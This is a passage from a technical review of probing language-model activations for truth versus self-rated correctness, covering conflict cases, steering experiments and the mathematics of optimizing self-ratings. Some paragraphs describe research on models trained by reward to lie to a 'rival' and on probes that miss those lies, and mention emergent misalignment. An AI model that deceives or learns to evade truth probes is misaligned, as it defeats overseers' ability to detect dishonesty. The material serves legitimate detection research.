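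Probes and outputs also did well on different questions. On science questions, GPT-J's outputs were 84.1% accurate and the probe was 88.6% accurate, but a weighted average of the two reached 90.5%. The outputs must have contained some information that the probe missed, which doesn't fit a simple picture where the hidden states contain the truth and the outputs distort it.

On a set of true and false claims, both models' outputs were only about 50–51% accurate. A model can score this badly by giving almost every claim the same verdict, even if it has useful information about the claims. In an extreme case from *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time.

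A probe separated the valid conclusions from the invalid ones with an AUC of 0.964, compared with 0.887 for the difference between the model's raw scores for "yes" and "no". This difference was usually larger for valid conclusions, but "yes" scored higher even for the invalid ones. Subtracting one constant, chosen on other problems, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe had almost no advantage, with an AUC of 0.989 compared with 0.980 for the score difference.

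Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the model's output scores. This favors self-ratings, since the difference between the scores for "yes" and "no" is P(True) on another scale. But their premises gave the model all the information it needed, so the result may not hold when a model has to recall facts. A constant bias towards "yes" also can't explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because adding the same amount to every rating doesn't change their order.

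Training might explain part of the probe's advantage over P(True). Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on 2,000 labelled questions of the same four kinds, while P(True) used the model without further training. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL itself on labelled examples, its outputs beat the probe on two of the three sets, by 6.9 and 4.0 points, and lost by 1.7 on the other.

### What else a probe can learn

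A probe can use anything that correlates with the labels in its training data, including facts that also appear in the test. For example, training data that include the fact that Ann is married to Bob also contain the answer to "Who is Bob married to?" Gekhman and colleagues removed such overlaps.

A probe may also be flexible enough to learn labels that have nothing to do with what the model represents. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced a check for this, in which researchers train a second probe on random labels. The difference in accuracy is the selectivity:

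$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real labels} - \text{accuracy on the random labels}.$$

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that when a probe's selectivity is low, its success doesn't show that the activations encode the property. Bao and colleagues ran a different check by giving Llama 3.1 8B random weights. Probes on statements about animals then had AUCs of 0.50 to 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model, so the pattern didn't come from the probes themselves.

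Neither check rules out that probes detect a real property of the text that happens to accompany truth. Villuri and colleagues found that when models write their own answers, as in most probing studies, ten features of the visible text matched or beat probes on new data. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied small models that run their layers repeatedly. Before a model stated an answer, its activations predicted whether the answer would be right, but token confidence and simple features of the question did about as well. On a logic task, however, the activations also distinguished right from wrong answers to the same question, which features of the question can't do.

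Gekhman and colleagues' design leaves some room for such a cue. In training, every right answer matched the database's wording exactly, while the models generated the wrong ones at a high-randomness setting. The right answers added for the test came from the same database, so the probe may have partly recognized the style of an entry. The models were told to reply with just a name, so many wrong candidates probably looked similar to the right ones, but it would still be useful to compare the probe with a classifier that saw only the text.

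Villuri and colleagues removed such cues with a puzzle in which an ant moves around a grid and the model judges a claim about its final position. Every wrong position was the right answer to another puzzle, so the claim alone didn't indicate whether it was true. On short paths, the probe had an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.59 for the model's output scores. On long paths, both were close to chance. The short-path gap is harder to dismiss, although it comes from tracking moves rather than recalling facts.

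The labels can be ambiguous. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that if the true answer in training is always the one the model should give, a probe can't distinguish the two. The same problem arises when the true answer is always the one the model endorses, and conflict cases, where those answers differ, address it.

### Another model's activations

If a probe reads information specific to one model, it should work less well on another model's activations. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* with Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of similar size. Each model read the same questions, and probes on its activations predicted whether that model, or one of the others, would answer correctly.

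Across all questions, a model's own activations did not reliably predict its success better than another model's activations did. But the models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems, so a probe on Gemma could predict Llama's success largely by predicting Gemma's.

Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. A model's own activations now gave better predictions on factual questions. This advantage appeared from the early-to-middle layers onward, which is consistent with the probe detecting recall. There was no advantage on maths problems, perhaps because the difficulty lies in the problem itself and any model can represent it.

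The factual advantage was small, averaging 0.015 to 0.034 in AUC across layers for the three main models with a larger Qwen model included in the comparison. The reported figures imply AUCs of only about 0.50 to 0.57 for the models' own probes, which is close to guessing.

Selecting cases where the models disagree also makes the other model's probe look worse, because any signal of that model's own success now predicts the wrong result. The resulting advantage would still be evidence of model-specific information, but it is hard to interpret as a measure of how much one model knows about itself.

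These probes use only the question, so their predictions are closer to a person's feeling of knowing than to confidence in a particular answer. They kept much of their success on factual questions when Ashuach and colleagues reduced the questions to names and nouns, which suggests that the probes relied heavily on whether the subject was familiar. The experiment gives some evidence that a model's activations contain model-specific information about whether recall will succeed, but it doesn't test whether they are better than another model's activations for choosing between answers.

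### Information the model may not use

A probe can show that a model's hidden states contain information without showing that the model uses it. Gekhman and colleagues' probe ranks answers better than P(True) does, so P(True) doesn't make full use of the information the probe reads. A developer could reward the probe's score instead, but would then be optimizing for the score of a classifier trained on labels rather than the model's self-rating.

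Marks and Tegmark tested whether models use the truth information that a probe finds in their activations. They had LLaMA-2 models label statements about Spanish vocabulary as true or false, which is close to asking for P(True). For false statements, they shifted the activations in the probe's "true" direction, far enough to raise the probe's average score for false statements to its average for true ones. An effect of 0 means that the model's labels didn't change, and 1 means that it called false statements true as confidently as it did true statements.

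They used statements about cities to find the direction in two ways. One was the usual probe, and the other subtracted the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. Both classified the vocabulary statements about equally well, but in the 13-billion-parameter model the usual probe's direction had an effect of 0.13, while the difference in averages had an effect of 0.77. So a direction can separate true statements from false ones and still have little influence on the model's verdict.

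A direction can also change a model's verdicts even when probes trained on the same text are poor at recognizing truth in general. The difference in averages between likely and unlikely text had an effect of 0.70 on the same model. This direction may have worked so well because likely wording and truth were strongly correlated in these vocabulary statements (0.95 in the 70-billion-parameter model). When a false statement sounds likely, raising the verdict by moving in that direction could make the model accept it.

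## Tests where truth and self-rating disagree

Models usually endorse their correct answers, so a probe that detects endorsement can appear to detect correctness. Suppose a model gives 50 correct answers and 50 wrong ones, endorses 45 of the correct ones, and rejects 45 of the wrong ones. A probe that detected endorsement perfectly, and nothing else, would have an AUC of 0.90 for correctness. But among the five correct answers the model rejects and the five wrong answers it endorses, the probe would rank every wrong answer above every correct one.

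Cases where truth and self-rating disagree can reveal the mistake that more answers of the same kind would not. Plausibility needs a similar test because it also tends to occur together with correctness.

### Sorting answers into four groups

Lu collected conflict cases from Qwen 2.5 (7B and 14B), Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. The questions were maths problems with numerical answers and film questions that asked which actor played a certain character. Each model answered each question eight times. If the eight included both correct and wrong answers, Lu picked one of each at random and asked the model whether it believed each answer was correct. The pair stayed in the study only if both ratings were at most 0.3 or at least 0.7. This gave four groups:

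| | Model endorses the answer | Model rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | A | B |
| Answer is wrong | C | D |

Groups B and C are the conflict cases. Let $\mu_A$ be the average activation for group A, and so on. The obvious way to look for a truth direction is to subtract the average for rejected wrong answers from the average for endorsed correct ones:

$$W_{\text{mixed}} = \mu_A - \mu_D.$$

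Correctness and endorsement both change between these two groups, so Lu split the difference into two parts:

$$W_{\text{self}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\mu_A - \mu_B) + (\mu_C - \mu_D)\big],$$

$$W_{\text{correct}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\mu_A - \mu_C) + (\mu_B - \mu_D)\big].$$

The direction $W_{\text{self}}$ compares endorsed answers with rejected ones that are equally correct. The direction $W_{\text{correct}}$ compares correct answers with wrong ones that received the same verdict. Their sum is $W_{\text{mixed}}$. An answer's score is the dot product of its activations with one of these directions.

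Lu also computed a direction in the usual way, by subtracting the average for all wrong answers from the average for all correct ones. This calculation does not use the model's ratings, but the direction can still reflect endorsement because the model endorses correct answers more often than wrong ones.

### Which direction carried over

Lu computed each direction on one subject and tested it on the conflict cases from the other. In the table, the first two columns of figures show the chance that a direction ranks an endorsed wrong answer above a rejected correct one. The last column shows the chance that $W_{\text{correct}}$ ranks the correct answer above the wrong one. All figures are averages over the middle-to-late layers.

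| Model | Computed on → tested on | Usual correctness direction: wrong answer higher | $W_{\text{self}}$: wrong answer higher | $W_{\text{correct}}$: correct answer higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | maths → films | 0.722 | 0.750 | 0.300 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | films → maths | 0.653 | 0.670 | 0.368 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | maths → films | 0.794 | 0.823 | 0.222 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | films → maths | 0.567 | 0.572 | 0.434 |
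| Qwen 2.5 14B | maths → films | 0.721 | 0.708 | 0.286 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | films → maths | 0.788 | 0.781 | 0.215 |
| OLMo 3 7B | maths → films | 0.874 | 0.928 | 0.167 |
| OLMo 3 7B | films → maths | 0.686 | 0.776 | 0.441 |

The usual correctness direction favoured the endorsed wrong answers in all eight tests, although its labels came only from the correct answers. Unlike the self-rating direction, the correctness direction did not keep its meaning in the new subject, even though its formula balances out endorsement.

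A change of subject can't be the whole explanation. When Lu computed the directions on some questions and tested them on others from the same subject, $W_{\text{correct}}$ still did worse than chance in seven of eight cases. The exception was Llama on maths, where its AUC on conflict cases was 0.693.

A score below 0.5 doesn't mean that the activations encode correctness backwards. In Lu's simplified model, correctness moves the activations by a vector $c$ (and wrongness by $-c$), while endorsement moves them by $s$ (and rejection by $-s$). The average difference between endorsed wrong answers and rejected correct ones is then

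$$\mu_C - \mu_B = 2s - 2c.$$

A direction $W$ gives endorsed wrong answers a higher score than unendorsed correct ones whenever $W \cdot s > W \cdot c$, where $s$ is the effect of endorsement and $c$ is the effect of correctness. So a correctness direction from maths will fail on film questions where the endorsed answer is wrong if it overlaps more with the effect of endorsement on film answers than with the effect of correctness.

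Another of Lu's analyses, which used all four groups and compared answers to the same question, suggests that this is what happened. Scores along $W_{\text{correct}}$ rose with correctness (coefficients of 0.10 to 0.23) but rose more with endorsement (0.35 to 0.69). When the model had given two answers to a question the same verdict, the correct one therefore tended to score slightly higher. But when correctness and the model's verdict disagreed, the effect of correctness was too small to outweigh that of the verdict.

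### Likelihood and the wording of the verdict

The self-rating direction detects more than likely wording. Lu removed the part of each score that a linear function of the answer's average token probability and length could predict, and the self-rating direction still transferred better than the correctness direction in all eight tests.

In the conflict cases on film questions, the correct answers that the models rejected tended to have higher token probability than the wrong answers they endorsed. This held for all four models, with AUCs from 0.546 to 0.692. On maths questions, the endorsed wrong answers tended to have higher probability. The models' verdicts on films must have depended on something that could override likely wording, and in these cases it led to the wrong verdict.

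The control does not account for other kinds of plausibility. An answer can involve a familiar actor, or recur in several of the eight samples, even if its exact wording is not especially likely. Lu notes that the ratings could reflect familiarity, evidence about the answer, or a general policy about when to say yes.

The directions also transferred to multiple-choice questions, where Lu inserted each option as if the model had chosen it. On MMLU (a broad exam) and a two-option version of TruthfulQA, the self-rating direction ranked conflict cases by endorsement with AUCs from 0.544 to 0.823. The correctness direction's AUC was below 0.5 in all 16 tests. Controlling for each option's probability and letter removed the gap between the directions in only one of the 16 tests, OLMo on TruthfulQA.

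Lu then replaced "Yes" and "No" with the letters X and Y, and averaged over both ways of assigning the letters. The self-rating direction still transferred better, so it wasn't merely detecting a readiness to say "yes". But some verdicts changed a lot. When OLMo answered yes or no on TruthfulQA, it firmly rejected 448 true options and firmly endorsed 84 false ones. With the letters, those counts were 102 and 318. A fixed cutoff such as 0.7 can therefore give quite different results for two versions of the same question.

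### Could endorsement still reflect knowledge?

Conflict cases are by definition the cases where the self-rating is wrong, so these results don't show that self-ratings track plausibility instead of truth.

Suppose a model sums up everything it knows about an answer in one number and endorses the answer if the number is positive. In conflict cases, where the model rejects a correct answer or endorses a wrong one, the correct answers then have negative numbers and the wrong answers have positive ones. A probe that read this number perfectly would rank every wrong answer above every correct one, even if the number were the best possible use of the model's knowledge. To do well on these cases, a probe needs information that the verdict doesn't use. The conflict test is therefore a good way to look for hidden knowledge, but it can't show whether the verdict comes from knowledge or plausibility.

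Lu's counts of the original pairs are more encouraging for self-ratings. The 12,438 pairs, drawn from the four models and two subjects, each contain a correct and a wrong answer to the same question. In 68% of pairs, the model gave both answers the same verdict. In 28% it endorsed only the correct answer, and in 3% only the wrong one. So when the verdicts differed, they favoured the correct answer 90% of the time.

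That is direct evidence of within-question ranking, although from a favourable sample. Lu excluded unsure ratings and used only questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. In the same counts, Qwen 2.5 7B endorsed both answers to 72% of its maths problems, so its verdicts on those problems were no help in choosing between them. The exact probabilities might still have separated these answers, but a rule that accepted anything above 0.7 would have accepted the wrong ones too.

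In the conflict test, more than 90% of the conflict cases came from pairs in which both answers received the same verdict, and each of these pairs supplies only one conflict case. Most comparisons were therefore between a rejected correct answer to one question and an endorsed wrong answer to another. A direction could do well on these comparisons by detecting questions on which the model endorses every answer. Lu reduced this risk by recomputing the directions from differences between answers to the same question, and the results barely changed. When the analysis compared answers to the same question, the self-rating direction still responded more to endorsement than to correctness.

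These experiments used four fairly small models and computed each direction as a difference between averages. A more flexible probe might find correctness information that these directions missed. Lu also didn't change any activations, so it is unclear whether the models use the self-rating direction to reach their verdicts. Kumaran and colleagues' experiments on the newline show that an assessment made before the request affects the rating, but they used a different model.

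### Recalling the wrong thing

A wrong answer may resemble a correct one internally because the model produced both in the same way. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* gives the example of Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in text. This association helps a model answer where he studied, but can lead it to give the wrong birthplace.

The researchers looked for such errors in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much each model's predictions changed. They called an error associated if it depended on the name more than the average correct answer did, and unassociated otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

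Standard detection methods separated the unassociated errors from Llama's correct answers with AUCs of about 0.86 to 0.93, but the AUCs for the associated errors were only 0.48 to 0.69. The paper concludes that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true.

How the researchers sorted the errors partly explains this contrast. They classed an error as associated if it depended on the subject's name at least as much as a typical correct answer does, so a detector that relied on this dependence was bound to fail on those errors. The researchers acknowledge that this makes their finding about the flow of information from the name circular. But associated errors also resembled correct answers when the researchers disturbed other parts of the process, which the sorting rule had not used.

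Subject familiarity probably explains some of the success at detecting unassociated errors, because a detector could do well by flagging answers about obscure subjects. On the least-viewed Wikipedia subjects, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated errors and 5% were correct. On the most-viewed subjects, 52% were correct, 34% were unassociated errors and 14% were associated errors. Associated errors therefore made up about 29% of the errors on the most-viewed subjects but only about 1% on the least-viewed, so they are most common where familiarity makes an answer look safe.

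This cue can favour one answer over another. "Chicago" has a stronger link to Obama than most cities do, so a self-rating that responded to the strength of that link would be higher for "Chicago" than for an unrelated wrong answer, and might even be higher than for the right one. The experiment doesn't compare rival answers to the same question, so it can't show how often this happens.

### Changes in wording and context

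If a direction represents truth, rephrasing a statement without changing its meaning should leave its score about the same. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that probes separated true from false statements less well after superficial changes in how the statements were presented. This happened across several probing methods, model families and datasets, including in models that normally answered the benchmark questions correctly.

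The paper's explanation is that models judge truth partly by how closely a statement resembles their training data. If so, likely wording would be part of the truth signal. This is consistent with Lu's likelihood control, which concerned differences between answers in one ordinary format. Likelihood might not explain which of those answers a model endorses but still affect whether the model can represent a strangely worded statement as true or false.

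The text before a statement matters too, as it should if it is relevant. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tested this by putting a premise before each claim. For example, the premise that four children are playing in some water came before the claim that the children are wet.

On school science questions, one of Schouten and colleagues' probes on Llama 2 7B gave claims an average probability of being true of 0.50 without a premise, 0.78 after a supporting premise and 0.24 after a contradicting one. But irrelevant text also moved the scores. An unrelated premise had about 90% of the effect of a relevant one, and a string of random characters had slightly more effect than a relevant premise. The researchers had trained this probe on claims without premises. When they trained it on claims with premises, the effect fell to 58% of a relevant premise's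 for unrelated premises and 52% for random characters.

The measure is a ratio between the effects of relevant premises and irrelevant text, and it improved partly because the models responded more to relevant premises. Irrelevant text still had a substantial effect. These models are old, but the effect of the assistant label showed that P(True) has a similar weakness.

Schouten and colleagues also moved Llama 2 13B's activations for a premise along a truth direction. This changed the probability of the claim that followed in the expected way, by at most about ten percentage points. These directions therefore seem to play some part in how the model reasons from one statement to the next, even though they are sensitive to irrelevant text.

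### Falsehoods that people used to believe

Tests on uncontroversial facts can't distinguish truth from common belief, but the two differed on some statements in the past. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) built sets of false statements around 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie. The character would have believed some of these statements, such as that a "luminiferous aether" carries light waves. Others were about similar topics but would have seemed false even then.

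A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements gave the once-believed falsehoods an average score of −1.10 and the other falsehoods −0.97. Statements that were true both then and now averaged +0.41. So the probe wasn't detecting whether people had ever widely believed a claim. A separate probe distinguished the two kinds of falsehood with 95.2% accuracy, but its direction was almost perpendicular to the first probe's.

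This is good evidence that a truth direction can differ from one kind of plausibility. But modern books generally describe the aether as a mistake, so what most people now believe about it matches the truth. A harder test would use falsehoods that most people still believe, as TruthfulQA is meant to do.

Sturgeon and colleagues also tested whether playing a character changes the probe's reading. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 300 questions and answers in each character's voice. On a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones, this training raised the score for once-believed falsehoods by only 0.05. The models could speak as Darwin, but they defended only 14% of these falsehoods when a user replied that many experts disagreed. A more intensive form of character training raised the score by 0.12, and the models then defended 62% of the falsehoods.

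The largest change was in models with emergent misalignment, broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow task, such as giving bad medical advice. In the Llama version, falsehoods that denied or excused historical atrocities rose by 0.28. The truth direction also changed. Its cosine similarity with the original was about 0.58, compared with about 0.97 after the simpler character training (1 means no change). A probe that was accurate before training may therefore measure something different afterwards.

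The once-believed statements are all false, so something other than truth must explain the differences in their probe scores. Sturgeon and colleagues found that the characters defended about 7% of the statements with fairly low scores and 27% of those with fairly high scores. The correlation was weak (0.21), but it fits Lu's finding that a direction computed from truth labels can also vary with what the model will endorse.

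### Statements that are neither true nor false to the model

A probe with two categories has to put every statement on one side or the other. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that this is a mistake, because a model may have no useful information about a statement or its opposite. For a statement $\phi$ and the model's knowledge $K$, they define three cases:

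- The statement is true for the model if $P(\phi \mid K)$ reaches a certain threshold.
- It is false for the model if $P(\text{not } \phi \mid K)$ reaches a threshold.
- It is neither if both probabilities fall short.

The datasets contain statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. The "neither" statements use invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." The method trains one detector each for true, false and neither, then combines the results into a probability for each category. It also searches the tokens for where the signal appears, since a sentence about Riga's location can't be true or false until it names a country.

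Across 16 models, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found a "neither" signal distinct from the signals for true and false, which weren't mirror images of each other. Common two-category probes didn't give a reliable direction that worked on other data, and in some settings they did worse than asking the model directly.

P(True) has the same limitation as a two-category probe. A rating of 50% could mean that the model has strong evidence on both sides or that it has never encountered the subject. A third option could distinguish these cases.

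The invented names make the result less conclusive. Ferrando and colleagues had already found features that respond to unknown names, so the third signal may be responding to an unfamiliar name like "Staakess". A model might represent real but forgotten facts differently. To show that the signal detects missing knowledge in general, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad would need "neither" statements about familiar subjects.

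### One truth direction or several

Researchers disagree about how widely a truth direction applies. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) proposes that some truth directions work across many domains, some work in only one, and others fall in between. If so, a direction's failure to transfer from maths to films wouldn't rule out a separate truth direction for films, or a broader one that is only weakly represented in maths and film answers.

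This is a fair objection to drawing general conclusions from two subjects, but it explains less about Lu's tests within a subject, where the correctness direction also usually failed on conflict cases. Successful transfer is ambiguous too. Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on simple statements could rank exam answers, but their tests didn't isolate conflict cases, so the probes might have carried over a signal of endorsement.

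Better training examples can sometimes help a probe separate truth from other properties. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) found that a direction learned only from affirmative statements mixed truth with whether a statement was affirmative or negated. Adding negated statements to the training data separated the two.

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, a prompt gives a model a secret number, 0 or 1, and a user asks for it. The model is supposed to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. For allies, the true number and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained on those conversations can't distinguish them. For rivals they are always opposite, so the probe's AUCs for the true number and the prescribed answer add up to exactly 1.

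One version of Gemma 2 9B learned through rewards to lie to every rival. A probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUC of 0.006 for the true number when tested on rivals. The model still represented the true number, since a probe trained on both kinds of conversation, using the same activations, had an AUC of 1.000.

Checking accuracy on honest conversations didn't reveal the problem. In another test with Llama 3.1 8B, two probes were 100% accurate on conversations with allies under the same prompt, but on conversations with rivals, one had an AUC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

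The successful probes were trained on both kinds of conversation, which gave them about twice as many examples and required someone to supply the true answer for cases where the model was supposed to lie. The prompt also stated the number, so the probes might have picked up information copied from the prompt rather than a judgement about truth. When Gemma instead had to work the number out by comparing two quantities, a probe trained on both kinds of conversation was at chance through layer 16 but reached an AUC of 1.000 at a later layer. This makes simple copying less likely, though the task still didn't require the model to recall a fact.

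Results also depend on which layer is probed. In the secret-number game, even probes trained only on ally conversations could often identify the true number in rival conversations at earlier layers, and ranked it backwards only at later layers. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2024) found that probes trained on truthful contexts usually tracked the model's knowledge in the middle layers, even when its output differed. Lu's main results average over a broad range of middle and late layers, but the correctness direction mostly stayed near or below chance across that range.

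A direction that detects the truth well may have little effect on what a model says, as with one of Marks and Tegmark's probes. When *The Truth Was Never Gone* used the successful direction to steer the version of Gemma that lied to every rival, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful. In a version that lied because of its instructions, the direction learned only from allies was worse at detecting the truth but had a larger effect on the answers.

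## The mathematics of maximizing a self-rating

A short calculation shows how raising a self-rating affects accuracy, whatever the rating measures. It assumes ideal training, which always finds the best model for its objective.

### Old probability times exp(rating/β)

A model trained only to maximize a rating could drift into nonsense that happens to score well, so developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. For a single question, let $p_0(a)$ be the probability that the original model gives answer $a$, $p(a)$ the probability after training, and $r(a)$ the rating of that answer, between 0 and 1. The objective is

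$$\sum_a p(a)\,r(a) \;-\; \beta \sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{p_0(a)}.$$

The first sum is the average rating. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones and is zero when they are the same. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly differences between the two are penalized.

*Learning When to Think* (2026) derives the optimum with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. Setting the derivative for each $p(a)$ to zero gives

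$$r(a) - \beta\left[\log\frac{p(a)}{p_0(a)} + 1\right] + \lambda = 0.$$

So $\log\,[p(a)/p_0(a)]$ equals $r(a)/\beta$ plus a constant that is the same for every answer, and therefore

$$p(a) = \frac{p_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{a'} p_0(a')\,e^{r(a')/\beta}.$$

Each answer's new probability is its old probability times exp(rating/β), divided by $Z$ so that the probabilities sum to 1. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) points out that physicists know this as the Boltzmann distribution and that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

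When we compare a right answer $R$ with a wrong answer $W$, $Z$ cancels:

$$\frac{p(R)}{p(W)} = \frac{p_0(R)}{p_0(W)} \times e^{[r(R)-r(W)]/\beta}.$$

Only the difference between the two ratings matters, so in the earlier twenty-answer example training would change nothing, despite the AUC of 0.90.

### A worked example

Suppose a model faces two questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. On the first, the right answer has probability 0.6 and rating 0.8, and the wrong one has probability 0.4 and rating 0.4. On the second, the right answer has probability 0.4 and rating 0.5, and the wrong one has probability 0.6 and rating 0.8.

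With $\beta = 0.2$, the odds of the right answer to the first question rise by a factor of $e^{0.4/0.2} \approx 7.4$, which raises its probability to 0.92. On the second question the factor is $e^{-0.3/0.2} \approx 0.22$, and the probability falls to 0.13.

| $\beta$ | Right answer, first question | Right answer, second question | Mean accuracy | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
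| 1 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| Approaching 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

Accuracy rises slightly and then returns to where it started, while the rating keeps climbing. A result by Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, explains why. They prove it for one particular rating, but the same argument works for any fixed one. As $1/\beta$ increases, accuracy on a question changes at a rate equal to the covariance between correctness and rating. With two answers, and $p$ as the current probability of the right one, this is

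$$p(1-p)\,[r(R)-r(W)].$$

At the start, accuracy changes at a rate of 0.096 on the first question and −0.072 on the second, so mean accuracy rises. But the first question approaches certainty sooner, which leaves less to gain, and once $\beta$ falls below about 0.25, the losses on the second question exceed the gains on the first. The mean rating changes at a rate equal to the rating's variance, which can't be negative, so the mean rating never falls. A rising self-rating during training is therefore no evidence that accuracy is rising.

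### The limit for accuracy

As $\beta$ approaches zero, all the probability goes to the top-rated answer, so accuracy tends to the share of questions whose top-rated answer is right. If several answers tie for the top rating, as "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" did in the opening example, they split the probability in proportion to their original probabilities.

In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) use "sharpening" to mean training a model towards answers it rates highly. They mainly study the case where the rating is the answer's log-probability. The optimal probability of an answer $a$ is then proportional to $p_0(a)^{1+1/\beta}$, which concentrates probability on answers the model already preferred. With $\beta = 0.2$, the exponent is 6. If the model initially gives one answer probability 0.6 and the only alternative 0.4, the first answer's probability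 rises to 0.92, whether or not it is correct.

This can still help. Tomihari and Sato raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition maths from 50.8% to 71.4% by sampling from an approximation of this distribution with an exponent of 4. On these problems, more likely solutions must usually have been better. With a model that had random weights, the same procedure also raised the likelihood of the answers, but accuracy stayed at zero.

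The limit can be misleading for answers that the model almost never gives. Ratings differ by at most 1, so training can multiply an answer's odds against a rival by at most $e^{1/\beta}$, or about 148 when $\beta = 0.2$. An answer with a probability of one in a million would remain very rare even with a perfect rating. Training that rewards only sampled answers may also never sample that answer, and so never reward it. Both problems matter for the hidden knowledge that Gekhman and colleagues found in answers the models never gave.

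### Picking the best of n samples

Best-of-n selection draws $n$ answers from the unchanged model and returns the one with the highest rating. In the example, the right answer to the first question wins if it appears at least once, which has probability $1 - 0.4^n$. The right answer to the second question wins only if every sample is right, which has probability $0.4^n$. Mean accuracy is therefore exactly 0.50 for every $n$, although the mean rating reaches 0.79 with four samples.

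The small gain from training disappears here because best-of-n uses only the order of the ratings. Training also depends on the size of the gap between them, which was larger on the first question. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a score that ranks every answer correctly is always optimal for best-of-n but can be worse for training than a less accurate score. One possible reason, based on the formula, is that a correct ranking with tiny gaps hardly changes the probabilities at a given $\beta$.

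For many possible answers, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give the accuracy of best-of-n as

$$V_n = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n\,u^{n-1}\,du,$$

where $u$ is an answer's position in the ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, and $Q(u)$ is the chance that an answer at that position is right. With 64 samples, about half the weight falls on the top 1% of answers. More samples make the result worse only if accuracy declines somewhere towards the top of the ranking, and an average such as AUC can hide that decline. In one of their simulations, quality fell as $n$ grew even though the score had a ranking accuracy of 0.828. On public collections of answers scored by separately trained reward models, such failures were rare and occurred only in code generation. Self-ratings might do worse, because the model that makes an error also rates it.

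Ties cause a different problem. If a rater only replies yes or no, best-of-n picks at random among the answers that got a yes. According to *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026), the chance that such an answer is right is

$$\frac{p(1-m)}{p(1-m) + (1-p)f},$$

where $p$ is the share of samples that are right, $m$ the share of right answers that the rater rejects, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A rater that accepts everything has $m = 0$ and $f = 1$, so the chance is just $p$ and selection gains nothing. Lu's Qwen model came close to this on many maths problems, where it endorsed both the right answer and the wrong one.

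### The sharpening theorem for majority votes

Some developers reward agreement instead of a rating. The model answers a question several times, and each answer earns 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 if it doesn't. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, prove where this leads. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check.)

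Let $P$ be the total probability of the majority answer. Because the rewards are 1 and 0, a full update, meaning one that reaches the optimum, gives

$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}}{1-P_{\text{new}}} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, the probability of a majority answer rises from 0.40 to 0.64, 0.83 and 0.93 over three full updates. With $\beta = 0.2$, it reaches 0.99 after one update.

The theorem makes two assumptions. The majority answer must stay the same in every round, and each update must cover at least some minimum fraction $\eta$ of the distance to the optimum. Then $P$ tends to 1. Near the end, the remaining gap $1-P$ shrinks each round by a factor of at most

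$$1 - \eta\,(1 - e^{-1/\beta}).$$

For full updates ($\eta = 1$) this factor is $e^{-1/\beta}$, the rate stated in the theorem, but real training takes much smaller steps. Correctness doesn't appear in the calculation, so final accuracy is the share of questions whose initial majority answer was right. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) had already stated a similar result.

The first assumption is reasonable with many samples. In a check on four maths problems with 1,024 samples each, the majority answer never changed. With few samples, chance can decide the winner. If two answers have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, the less likely one wins a vote among seven samples 39% of the time. One full update with $\beta = 0.2$ would then raise its probability to 0.99. Small updates reduce this risk because they average over many votes.

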